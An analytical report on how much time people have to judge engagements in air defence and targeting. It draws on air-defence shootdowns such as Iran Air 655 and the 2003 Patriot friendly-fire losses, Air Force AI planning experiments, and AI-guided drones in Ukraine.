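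ARI would exempt these systems from its proposed five-second minimum, along with the guns that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. It argues that physics sets the time available in both cases. The exemption for the guns is less clearly justified. A mortar round in the earlier example left 11 seconds for a decision, and the gun's own shells can travel far enough to endanger aircraft. An operator may have time to check that the sky is clear, so a general exemption would give up a useful safeguard.

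### Hold, tight and free

*Rules of engagement* are a force's instructions about when its members may use their weapons. They can be long and may depend on legal distinctions, so air-defence crews also get a much shorter instruction, the *weapons control status*. The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023) sets out three levels of this status for use against drones.

| Status | Drone identified as hostile | Unidentified drone | Drone identified as friendly |
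|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Fire only in self-defence or on orders from above | Fire only in self-defence or on orders from above | Do not fire |
| Weapons tight | Fire | Do not fire | Do not fire |
| Weapons free | Fire | Fire | Do not fire |

"Weapons tight" and "weapons free" differ mainly in how the crew treats a drone that nobody has identified. Identifying a drone is the hardest and slowest part of the judgement, so a commander who declares "weapons free" saves the crew a lot of time, but also accepts that the crew will shoot down any friendly drone it fails to recognise.

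The weapons control status is set separately from the weapon's mode. Under "weapons free", a person who approves every shot may still fire at an unknown aircraft within the rules. An automatic weapon under "weapons tight" would not fire at the same aircraft, provided its software followed the status correctly. The second arrangement could be safer even though a person is less involved at the moment of firing.

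The Army lets a commander set a different status for each weapon, block of airspace or type of aircraft. For example, a base could declare "weapons free" against drones below 200 metres on its northern side, and keep "weapons tight" for helicopters and for everything to the south, where its own aircraft land.

Every headquarters between the weapon and the person with authority to fire also adds a delay. The Army passes drone warnings by radio from platoon to company to battalion to brigade, and acknowledges that relaying a warning takes time. If the brigade kept the authority to fire, a platoon's request would go up that chain and the answer would come back down, requiring six messages. At 10 seconds each, these would take a minute, during which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers almost 1.7 kilometres. In the earlier example of a drone over open ground, this would use up 60 of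 the 85 seconds available.

To respond faster, the Army lets units delegate the authority to fire to lower levels. Its counter-drone manual warns them to weigh that speed against the risk of shooting down friendly drones. Junior leaders are closer to the target but often know less about what else is flying, because smaller units may lack the systems that show the current air picture.

Crews get a separate warning about how likely an attack is: white for improbable, yellow for probable, and red for imminent or in progress. The warning is a signal to get ready and does not change what they may shoot at, though expecting an attack may make them more inclined to see one.

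### Drone defence

Drones strain these arrangements because they are cheap enough to arrive in large numbers and small enough for radar to detect late. Colonel Marc Pelini said in 2021 that a person had to authorise each engagement at some point. He added that against swarms of hundreds or thousands of drones, the defence should work as fast as possible to provide firing solutions to the operator, "or operate within a set of parameters", according to DefenceTalk.

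Pelini was describing two arrangements. In the first, the computer works out which weapon should fire at which drone, and a person approves the result. In the second, a person sets the limits and the computer works inside them, much as Aegis does under its doctrine. If each judgement takes five seconds, a person using the first arrangement can't keep up with a large swarm, while the second can continue for as long as the weapons last.

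General Murray leaned towards the second arrangement when Osborn interviewed him for *A Debate's Brewing Over Allowing AI To Destroy Drone Swarms*. He asked whether a machine could make "the initial decision" about which weapons to use and in what order, provided no human life was involved. Osborn describes this as a "non-lethal" use of autonomous weapons. The term fits only if the target is unmanned and the wreckage will fall where there are no people, and people have to establish both before they switch the weapon on.

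The most detailed advice on how people should supervise such weapons is in a 2021 JAPCC essay by three specialists from a company that works on how people and machines interact. They recommend *management by consent*, which requires the operator's active consent, over *management by exception*, in which the operator steps in only when something looks wrong. They prefer consent because long, uneventful watches encourage automation bias.

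They also warn about "brittle" automation, which copes with a growing problem until it suddenly fails. If an unmanned boat has seaweed round its propeller, for example, the software keeps adding power to hold position, so everything seems normal until the engine reaches its limit. They want the software to alert the operator to the extra power early on, and to reduce the level of automation as conditions get worse. An air-defence computer could similarly warn the crew that jamming has made its identifications less reliable, while there is still time to leave automatic mode.

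The essay argues that new weapons should start with a person in the loop during testing, training and early service, and might then move to a person on the loop. This is sensible, but the essay mostly proposes experiments and reports none, so it gives no evidence of how well operators supervise when they have only seconds to act.

More recent US policy has focused on giving local commanders more freedom. In December 2025 the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) signed guidance on drones over military sites in the United States. It replaced about ten older memoranda and gave commanders discretion to defend their airspace, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations* reports that the guidance also no longer strictly limits defensive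 action to the area within a site's boundaries.

This should shorten the delay in asking for permission without handing any decision to a computer. But it also lets commanders act over a wider area, and they have less control over who flies outside the fence than inside it.

In July 2026, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force released a handbook that takes a cautious approach to AI. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles* reports that the handbook treats AI as a way to sort sensor data and flag anomalies, not to decide what to engage. The task force expects to allow more autonomy in combat than at home. The handbook is an introductory guide and does not bind commanders as doctrine would, but it shows that officials were not removing people from engagement decisions simply because drones are fast.

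The handbook also puts shooting a drone down last, after measures such as disrupting it. Blocking a drone's control signal seems safer to authorise in advance than gunfire, because a mistake may do less harm. However, according to the Army's counter-drone manual, a jammed drone may crash and cause damage, and jamming can interfere with friendly equipment on the same frequencies.

Companies that sell counter-drone weapons expect to go further. Barrett (2026), in *'It's not science fiction'*, reports that Michael Hiatt, the chief technology officer of Epirus, told a conference in September 2026 that people would begin in the loop. Hiatt wanted to work towards a system in which they start the loop and end up outside it. He has a product to sell, and his remarks do not describe military policy. People would still decide whether to start such a system, so its safety would depend heavily on what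 they knew about the airspace at that moment.

### Sharing the sky

Pre-authorisation works best against a distinctive target in an area the defender controls. A missile skimming the waves towards a warship in the open ocean meets both conditions. This is roughly why campaigners against autonomous weapons have treated Phalanx as acceptable. They argue that it works within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, fires at munitions and not people, and lets a person override it. US policy also exempts some such defences from its extra review of autonomous weapons, although critics dispute whether control exercised beforehand is enough.

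The risk rises quickly when other aircraft share the space. Suppose one innocent aircraft in 1,000 matches the rule for automatic fire. In the open ocean, where perhaps one aircraft an hour passes, allowing automatic fire for 30 minutes carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of a mistaken match. If the same weapon and rule are used near an airport with 40 aircraft an hour, and automatic fire is allowed for eight hours, 320 aircraft will pass and the chance that at least one will match is 27 percent.

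Shortening the permission to 30 minutes would cut the risk near the airport to about 2 percent. A narrower rule, matched by only one innocent aircraft in 10,000, would cut the risk over eight hours to about 3 percent, but it might miss an enemy missile that flies slightly higher or slower than expected.

Armed forces can also give friendly aircraft set routes. The Army calls this *procedural identification*, which means judging whose side an aircraft is on by where, when, how high and in which direction it is flying. Friendly pilots might get a corridor for returning to base, so the weapon's crew can be more suspicious of aircraft outside it. The method is quick but depends on everyone following the plan, and a pilot with a damaged aircraft may take the shortest way home. The Army therefore prefers *positive identification*, which is based on the aircraft's own characteristics, and generally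 combines the two.

Neither method works well for small drones. The Army acknowledges that many friendly drones carry no friend-or-foe equipment and both sides may fly the same model. A National Academies report suggests that an operator can tell friend from foe by combining sensor data with intelligence and knowledge of where friendly drones are flying. A unit can write down some of that knowledge before an attack, but the record is out of date as soon as a neighbouring platoon launches a drone without telling anyone.

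Ballistic missiles are relatively easy to tell from friendly aircraft, yet Patriot batteries have mistaken friendly aircraft for missiles and shot them down. However carefully commanders write the rules for firing, someone must keep checking that conditions in the air still match their assumptions, and withdraw permission to fire when they don't.

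## What do air-defence accidents show about time and human control?

Air-defence crews have shot down airliners and friendly jets after anything from about ten seconds to seven minutes of warning. Investigators have reconstructed some of these accidents in enough detail to show whether the crew ran out of time or went wrong in some other way.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing everyone on board, roughly 290 people. The *Vincennes*, which was equipped with the Aegis combat system, was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used.

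The captain of the *Vincennes*, Will Rogers, had reason to fear an air attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Bode and Watts write that the *Stark*'s crew had observed the jet for an hour, but their captain decided not to fire. The Navy then gave captains in the Gulf more freedom to shoot first. Shortly before the *Vincennes* accident, Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and American intelligence warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend.

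The timeline in the table comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which combined the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

| Minutes since detection | Distance from the ship | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 87 km | The radar detects the airliner just after take-off |
| About 2 | About 74 km | The crew begins to send radio warnings |
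| About 3 | 63 km | An operator picks up a military identification code, and the crew labels the aircraft an F-14 |
| About 4 | 52 km | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away; an officer suggests that it may be an airliner |
| About 5 | 37 km | Rogers holds fire |
| About 6:40 | 28 to 22 km | Rogers begins to hear that the aircraft is descending |
| 7:05 | About 21 km | Rogers turns the firing key |
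| 7:22 | 19 km | Two missiles leave the ship |
| 7:43 | 15 km | The missiles hit the airliner |

The crew had seven minutes. Rogers learned of the possible threat late, so he had about four minutes, and less than one once the aircraft was close enough to force a decision. The official log doesn't support Bode and Watts's claim that only four minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire.

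Four minutes should be enough to judge one contact, and it is more than three times what a crew would have against the slower sea-skimming missile in the earlier example. But Rogers spent most of it on the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. He kept his main display on the boats and relied on an officer beside him to tell him about the aircraft.

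Much of what he heard was wrong or meant little. The crew labelled the aircraft an F-14 mainly because an operator received a military identification code once, in the first minutes of the flight. The airliner was sending only a civilian code. The senior officers who reviewed the investigation thought the military code might have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had pointed the ship's interrogator at the airport, and it would stay pointed there until someone moved it by hand. The code never appeared again, but the crew was already calling the aircraft an F-14 over its headsets and on its displays.

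The crew also took the aircraft's silence as a sign that it was hostile. The *Vincennes* sent five warnings on a military distress frequency and four on the civilian one, and the pilot answered none. Later reports cited by Bode and Watts suggest that he was probably not listening to either frequency. Silence was very weak evidence either way, because a hostile fighter would ignore the warnings and an airliner with its radio tuned elsewhere would not hear them.

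The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily until the missiles hit it, yet a petty officer repeatedly called out that it was descending and speeding up. Three others on watch believed the same. The officer beside Rogers passed this on as fact without looking at his console, which showed the aircraft climbing. He later said he had no reason to doubt the people who told him.

Military medical experts who examined the crew blamed fatigue, stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening misperceives whatever doesn't fit. Bode and Watts point to the computer instead. Aegis had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and the old number now belonged to an American jet far away. Anyone who looked up 4474 would have read the wrong aircraft's data. The official log shows that one console called up 4474 for five seconds about two minutes before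 the shot, when that jet was flying at 830 kilometres an hour. Some of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at almost exactly that speed, though it never went much above 710. This suggests that they may have been given the jet's data, but the investigators never found a satisfactory explanation for the altitude reports.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one report decided whether Rogers fired. General George Crist, who ran US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Crist's view seems more natural, since Rogers had held fire at 37 kilometres and fired within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent. But Rogers testified that the report was only one of many considerations, and the aircraft was also much closer by then.

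Even those 20 to 30 seconds were long enough for the officer to glance at his console. Waiting much longer would have been risky if the aircraft had been hostile. The ship's missiles became less effective inside about 19 kilometres, and an Iranian jet could launch a Maverick missile from up to 24 kilometres away. Another half-minute would have brought the aircraft about 6 kilometres closer.

The frigate USS *Sides*, about 33 kilometres away, saw much of the same radar picture, and its captain judged the aircraft harmless. He considered its course past his ship, its lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships and the behaviour of earlier flights. His judgement was easier because the aircraft was heading for the *Vincennes* and he was not in a gun battle. Bode and Watts cite a later account in which specialists on the *Sides* recognised the airliner's civilian code at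 virtually the moment the *Vincennes* fired. If that is right, slightly more time could have saved the flight, provided the *Sides* had told the *Vincennes* at once.

The *Vincennes* crew was also slow to operate its equipment. One operator pressed the button requesting a fire-control radar more than 20 times, but the requests failed because another officer had not completed the authorisation. That officer kept pressing "engage" at a prompt to select a weapon. A better-trained crew would have launched the missiles sooner.

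Aegis tracked the airliner accurately, and a person decided to fire. The US military was investigating its own ship and did not have the airliner's flight recorder. These limitations weaken the investigation's conclusions about blame (Crowe held Iran principally responsible) more than the times taken from the data tapes.

### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had mistaken the jet for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and had fired under its self-defence rules.

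The computer's criteria for identifying such a missile were too broad. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the official board of inquiry's findings, they were generic when they should have reflected the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had also failed, so the jet did not answer when the battery interrogated it.

ARI uses this accident to argue that people cannot supervise such weapons in the time available. It says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, a figure it attributes to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

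The British summary contradicts this, stating that the crew had "about one minute to decide whether to engage". Different starting points can't explain the gap. The time from detection to impact includes both the decision and the interceptor's flight, so it should be longer than the decision time. The British figure deserves more weight because it comes from the inquiry into the accident itself.

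A minute is about 200 simple reaction times and much longer than the 7 to 20 seconds in which drivers were still learning about a traffic scene. The crew could have used it to ask for help or to watch. Reacting faster would not have saved the airmen, but the board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", according to the summary, which also describes this crew as fully trained. Bode and Watts, drawing on a book by the former US soldier and defence analyst Paul Scharre, report that the person who decided to fire was a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training. Both descriptions may be true, since someone can complete training without ever having experienced a computer being wrong.

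The crews were also applying inherited habits of speed that were meant for heavier attacks than they faced. A US advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, found that Patriot's largely automatic procedure was designed for heavy missile attacks. But Patriot made only 11 engagements in the whole operation, according to Bode and Watts, and two of them hit friendly aircraft.

### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

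On 25 March, a Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16. The pilot took the lock for an enemy threat and attacked the battery. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The Army had already tried to fix the problem after the Tornado accident by having crews keep their launchers on standby, so that a battery could not fire until a person took a deliberate step. When a threat seemed to be approaching, the tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement, ordered the launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare, but the battery fired by itself.

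This happened because standby had disabled the launchers without changing the mode of the computer that controlled them. The battery was still set to engage automatically, and it had a track that it treated as a target. It lacked only a launcher that could fire, and the order to get ready made one available.

In a passage that ARI quotes, Hawley concludes that the tactical director either did not know that this would happen or forgot "in the heat of impending action". The safeguard therefore failed the first time it was needed. It had made "ready", which sounds like a preparatory order, an order to fire. An extra minute would have helped only if somebody had then remembered the setting. A console warning that "ready" would launch a missile at once, or switching the battery out of automatic mode, could have helped more.

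Hawley's broader criticism is that the Army automated most of the engagement and gave too little thought to the work left for people. According to Bode and Watts's account of his findings, Patriot gives operators few chances to influence an engagement. They must stay alert through long quiet periods, understand a system with more than 3.5 million lines of code, and recognise the rare moment when it is wrong. The Army had become so confident in the automation that it reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley considers it unreasonable to expect reliable supervision under these conditions. He also complains that the Army can satisfy a demand for human control by putting a "warm body" at the console.

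The Army knew before the war that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, and kept promising that a technical fix was near. The Defense Science Board wrote that many training exercises had exposed the poor performance of friend-or-foe identification, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

After the shootdowns, Patriot crews had to get specific permission from the Air Force authority controlling the airspace before firing. Hawley says this decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission first. The new rule probably protected friendly pilots, but it sacrificed the defence the battery was there to provide. A rule that distinguished between aircraft and ballistic missiles would have sacrificed less of that defence, but it would have relied on the same classification that had just failed.

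### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 air-defence unit fired two missiles at a Boeing 737 over Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had attacked two bases housing American troops in Iraq, and its air defences were on their highest alert in case the United States retaliated.

Iran first denied that a missile could have hit the aircraft, then blamed human error. A Revolutionary Guards commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the unit had received several warnings over the network that cruise missiles were on their way. According to accounts that Bode and Watts collect, the operator tried to get permission to fire but could not get through because of jamming or heavy traffic on the system. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar picture, and fired.

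Of the four accidents, this is the only one in which the time was very short. Ten seconds is still more than 30 times human reaction time, and an expert cited by Bode and Watts thought that the aircraft's speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor should have identified it as an airliner. But an operator who has just heard that cruise missiles are coming needs very little further evidence to conclude that an aircraft is one. The ten-second figure calls for some caution, because it comes partly from Iranian officials who had an interest in presenting the mistake as understandable.

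It is not clear whether the Tor was in automatic mode. Bode and Watts think manual operation is more likely, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the computer should not have confused them. If they are right, no automatic label contributed to the operator's mistake.

The unit was also cut off from air-traffic controllers in Tehran, who knew what Flight 752 was. A short-range Tor is mounted on a vehicle and often works without a connection to the country's wider radar network. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was also operating independently, as, apparently, was the Buk launcher that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 with 298 people on board. A crew in this position can use any extra time only to look at its own screen.

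Friendly-fire accidents have continued since then. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, an Aegis ship of the same class as the *Vincennes*, shot down a US Navy F/A-18. After the Iran Air disaster the Navy had spent seven years on research and changed the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error, but better displays evidently have not made such shootdowns impossible. The shootdown alone does not show whether the *Gettysburg*'s crew was short of time.

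### Automation or procedure?

Bode and Watts see a common cause in these accidents. They argue that decades of upgrades to the 28 systems in their catalogue have moved operators from controlling weapons to watching them, a role that is both minimal and "impossibly complex". Many of the close-in guns and missiles they list can detect and engage a target in about six seconds. In their view, people who attribute the accidents only to "human error" blame junior operators for how others designed and ran the system.

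They would call control meaningful only if the operator understands how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understands the situation, and can question the machine's output instead of simply trusting it. The Patriot crews in 2003 fell short on all three.

The F/A-18 case supports the argument best, because a battery fired when the person in charge had not meant it to. The Tornado case supports it fairly well, because although the battery's crew had a minute to decide, the computer had classified the jet as a missile and the Army had told them to trust the computer.

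The argument fits the *Vincennes* badly. Rogers turned the key himself, and the computer's altitude data would have helped the airliner if anyone had used it. Bode and Watts acknowledge that some analysts see this as a case of too little trust in the machine, whereas the Patriot crews trusted theirs too much. More scepticism of computers might have saved the Tornado, but the *Vincennes* crew needed to be more sceptical of one another. The six-second response times are also those of particular weapons in automatic mode, and no crew in these four accidents is known to have had so little time.

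Others blame training, identification and procedure. The Cove's *Lessons Learned Blue Blue Air Defence Capabilities*, an article on the Australian Army's professional-development site, emphasises that the Patriot crew could not see that the Tornado was flying as one of a pair, that its partner's friend-or-foe equipment was working, or that both were following the published airspace rules. The article judges that a crew with this information would have been more likely to override the computer. On this view, the automation can stay, but crews need a better connection to the rest of the force.

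An older accident also shows that people can make such mistakes without an automatic weapon. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots misidentified two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and shot them down while the crew of a radar aircraft was monitoring the area. This is roughly what happened on the *Vincennes*. The investigation found numerous human and technical failures, according to The War Zone's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare*.

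*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contributed to the *Vincennes* and Patriot accidents, and that the usual theories overlook this. For example, the *Vincennes*' large shared displays could not show an aircraft's altitude in real time, so Rogers had to look at another console or rely on what someone told him. The people who specified those displays years earlier therefore influenced his decision.

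These explanations overlap more than their proponents sometimes suggest. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published Hawley's paper, called the causes of the Patriot shootdowns "a complex mix of human and machine failures". Training people to trust a computer is a failure of training, but the Army would have had no reason to teach that trust without the automation. A useful way to separate training from automation is to ask whether the same crew, with the same information, would have fired if a person had to approve the shot. The crew that shot down the F/A-18 probably would not have, since the tactical director had not yet decided to fire. Requiring approval would have changed nothing on the *Vincennes*, where a person already had to give it. It would probably have made little difference for the Tornado unless someone had also told the Patriot crew to doubt the label.

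| Accident | Time to decide | Who or what fired | Main error in the information | Would a faster reaction have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | 7 minutes for the crew, about 4 for the captain, under 1 at the end | The captain | Crew labelled a climbing airliner a descending F-14 | No; checking the altitude might have |
| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | The crew, following an automatic classification | Computer labelled the jet an anti-radiation missile | No; waiting probably would have |
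| F/A-18, 2003 | No reliable figure | The battery, in automatic mode | Battery treated the jet as a target; the director did not realise that "ready" meant "fire" | No; knowing the setting would have |
| Flight 752, 2020 | About 10 seconds, by accounts that rely partly on Iranian officials | Probably the operator | Operator took an airliner for a cruise missile | No; a working link to headquarters might have |

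The right-hand column would look different for the *Stark*, whose captain had an hour, held fire and lost 37 sailors. A captain who learned only from that attack would shoot earlier, and Rogers, the captain of the *Vincennes*, had learned from it. Someone who learned only from the *Vincennes* would wait longer.

### The vetoes that nobody records

All of these cases are known because something went terribly wrong. When an operator dismisses a false alarm and does nothing, there is no wreckage and usually no inquiry. In 1988 the captain of the *Sides* judged the aircraft harmless without identifying it as an airliner, and his judgement probably became public only because the *Vincennes* fired.

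The accidents therefore cannot show how often human control works. If Patriot computers wrongly labelled 50 friendly aircraft as missiles during a war and the crews caught 48 of the errors, two aircraft would be lost, and two inquiries would describe crews who trusted a faulty label. If the computers made only two errors and the crews caught neither, the inquiries would read much the same, although the crews would have caught 96 percent of the errors in the first case and none in the second.

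The Patriot crews may have caught some of the system's errors. A reporter who travelled with Patriot batteries in 2003, quoted by Bode and Watts, described screens showing missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as ballistic missiles. If this happened often, something must have stopped most of these false tracks from leading to a launch. It may have been the crews, but a false track can also vanish by itself or fall outside the area the battery is defending.

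The same gap affects the case for automation. Accident investigations don't cover automatic engagements that correctly destroy a missile while the operator is still hesitating. To fill the gap, armed forces would need to count the machine's correct shots, the machine's mistakes that people stopped, those they let through, and the real threats that people wrongly failed to engage.

Some of this would be easy to collect. The *Vincennes*' tapes recorded the button presses at its consoles in 1988, so investigators could count an operator's failed requests for a radar. A navy could use similar recordings to find every contact that the computer or the crew labelled hostile but nobody fired at, then check what it was and how many seconds passed before someone identified it correctly.

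## Does offensive targeting need to be faster than a person can judge?

An attacker can usually choose when to strike, and can often wait until the next day, whereas an air-defence crew has to decide before the missile arrives. How quickly the attacker must act depends mainly on whether the target will still be there later.

In *planned targeting*, which US forces call deliberate targeting, staff choose a target, study it and assign a weapon to it before the operation begins. They can spend days on a bridge or a fuel depot because it doesn't move. In *dynamic targeting*, a target such as a rocket launcher that fires and drives away appears during operations and may soon be lost.

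When a target is about to leave, the time a person has to decide is how long the target stays, minus the time needed to find it and the weapon's flight time. Suppose a launcher stays put for 10 minutes after firing. If a surveillance drone finds it after 2 minutes and an artillery shell takes 1 minute to reach it, a person has 7 minutes to decide. If the only weapon is an attack drone 20 minutes away, the launcher will escape no matter how fast someone approves the strike.

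### Where the time goes

That 20-minute flight is realistic. C. J. Chivers visited Ukrainian drone units over 18 months for The New York Times Magazine. He reports in *Ukranian Drones* (2025) that a small attack drone often takes more than 20 minutes from launch to final approach. Pilots mostly fly these drones one at a time, and Russian soldiers escape between attacks. Taking 10 seconds to confirm the target adds less than 1 percent to a 20-minute flight.

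The table compares this flight with other steps in an attack. The first row comes from the Project Convergence exercises that General Murray described. The last row is calculated from the top speed that Chivers gives, about 113 kilometres an hour.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pass target data to artillery in a US Army exercise | Tens of minutes | Tens of seconds |
| Plan which weapons to use in a US Air Force experiment | 16 minutes for three plans | About 8 seconds for ten plans |
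| Fly a small attack drone to its target in Ukraine | Often more than 20 minutes | About the same |
| Steer that drone through the last 2 kilometres | About 1 minute | About 1 minute |

Computers save the most time on paperwork and communication, which gives a person more time to judge the target before it leaves. Faster computers won't speed up every judgement, though. For example, troops may have to watch a building for hours to learn whether families live there.

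### The Air Force's planning experiments

The planning times in the table come from DASH, a series of experiments in which the U.S. Air Force compared software with human staff in 2025. The Air Force claimed that in the first experiment, AI made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

In the second, seven teams had two weeks to write software that picked the best available weapon for an identified target. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, told reporters that the software produced ten plans in 8 seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software produced 400 times as many plans per second.

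But some of the plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. An officer has to know both the weapon and the forecast to catch that mistake. If checking takes a minute per plan, producing and checking ten plans takes just over 10 minutes, compared with 16 for the human staff. With checking included, the software is about 1.6 times as fast, assuming that the staff's own plans need no checking.

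The U.S. Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, is more favorable. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" but gives no error rate for the people. It also reports that one tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, and that a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90 percent.

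In the third experiment, in September 2025, the best tool produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable, according to Henley's official Air Force article, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, the project's director, explained some of the reasons the trained staff got more than half their plans wrong. The organisers deliberately set unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, for people who mostly knew air operations. They also put the staff under stress and gave them an hour. The company with the winning tool had reformatted the whole briefing package so that its software could read it.

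The 97 percent is also the best tool's score, and Henley gives no figures for the others. The simulation could not fully model weather, so people introduced its effects by hand. This may have made the third experiment a weak test of the kind of mistake General Claude described after the second.

Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting options was one of 13 steps in producing a plan. The experiments make a good case for letting software draft plans, but they did not test what happens if nobody approves the result.

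### Steering a drone and choosing its target

Near the Ukrainian village of Borysivka in 2025, a pilot called Lipa had orders to attack a Russian drone team hiding in warehouses. Russian jamming had already stopped two ordinary drones by cutting their radio links, so Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a drone that can finish an attack by itself. He and his navigator compared the camera image with a map, agreed on the building, and locked the drone onto it. The Bumblebee lost its connection on the way down but still hit the building. Chivers could not establish whether it harmed anyone.

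A person chose that target, and a machine steered the Bumblebee toward it. In the US terms introduced earlier, the Bumblebee was acting as a semi-autonomous weapon. Many reports of "AI drones" in Ukraine describe this arrangement, which engineers call *terminal guidance*.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the target | Who steers at the end | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A person | A person | Most small attack drones in Ukraine |
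| Terminal guidance | A person | The machine | The Bumblebee at Borysivka |
| Machine selection | A person chooses the area and type of target, and the machine picks the object | The machine | A Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, according to Ukrainian investigators |

Terminal guidance has spread quickly. Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly 2 million it built, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). By the end of 2025, one company, NORDA Dynamics, had supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules to front-line units. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that fixed-wing drones with AI targeting began striking Russian supply convoys relentlessly in the spring of 2026.

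The longer a drone steers itself, the more time passes between the pilot's decision and the strike. NORDA's early modules could guide a drone over the last 400 metres, which takes about 13 seconds at top speed. By summer 2025 its modules could guide one over 2 kilometres, which takes about 64 seconds. A bus could pull up beside the target in that time, and if jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't call off the attack. The longer range protects the drone from more jammers, but the pilot has to predict the scene a minute ahead.

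Machine selection seems to be much rarer. Chivers wrote at the end of 2025 that no publicly known drone in the war automated every step of a mission, though some could already identify targets at the end of a flight without a person. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in August 2026 that systems on the battlefield still largely had a human in the loop, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN.

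The Zaporizhzhia strike seems to be an exception. In July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded at a petrol station and killed three civilians. Ukrainian commanders and investigators say people sent the drone to the area and it then picked its own target, probably propane tanks, because its developers had trained it to recognise them. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that they found no communication antennas in drone wreckage from this and similar strikes. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, adds that the investigators recovered an Nvidia computer module and readable object-recognition software.

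Ukraine is a party to the war, so independent confirmation would help, but the missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering. They don't show how precisely the Russians had described the target beforehand. Speed was not the reason for leaving out a person, because propane tanks at a petrol station don't move. Someone could have picked them from a photograph before launch, or decided not to attack the petrol station.

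### Jamming, shortages and numbers

Jamming explains much of the demand for autonomy in Ukraine. In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn describe TFL-1, a guidance module that keeps guiding the drone if the data link fails after a person has chosen the target.

A planned attack can also need protection against losing its radio link. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian airbases in trucks and said it hit 41 aircraft. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal, followed a planned route using AI, and triggered their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. Planners had plenty of time to decide to attack parked aircraft, but the drones could still lose their signal during the attack.

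CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. It based the estimate on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in good results. It also counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" as good enough, but a near miss would endanger more bystanders in a town than in a field.

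If the estimate is roughly right, better steering saves far more time than faster approval could. Suppose a pilot sends drones one after another and each flight takes 20 minutes. At a 15 percent success rate, the pilot needs an average of 6.7 flights, or 133 minutes, per hit. At 75 percent, the pilot needs 1.3 flights, or 27 minutes. Even if a person spent a full minute approving each attack, the pilot would hit targets almost five times as often as before.

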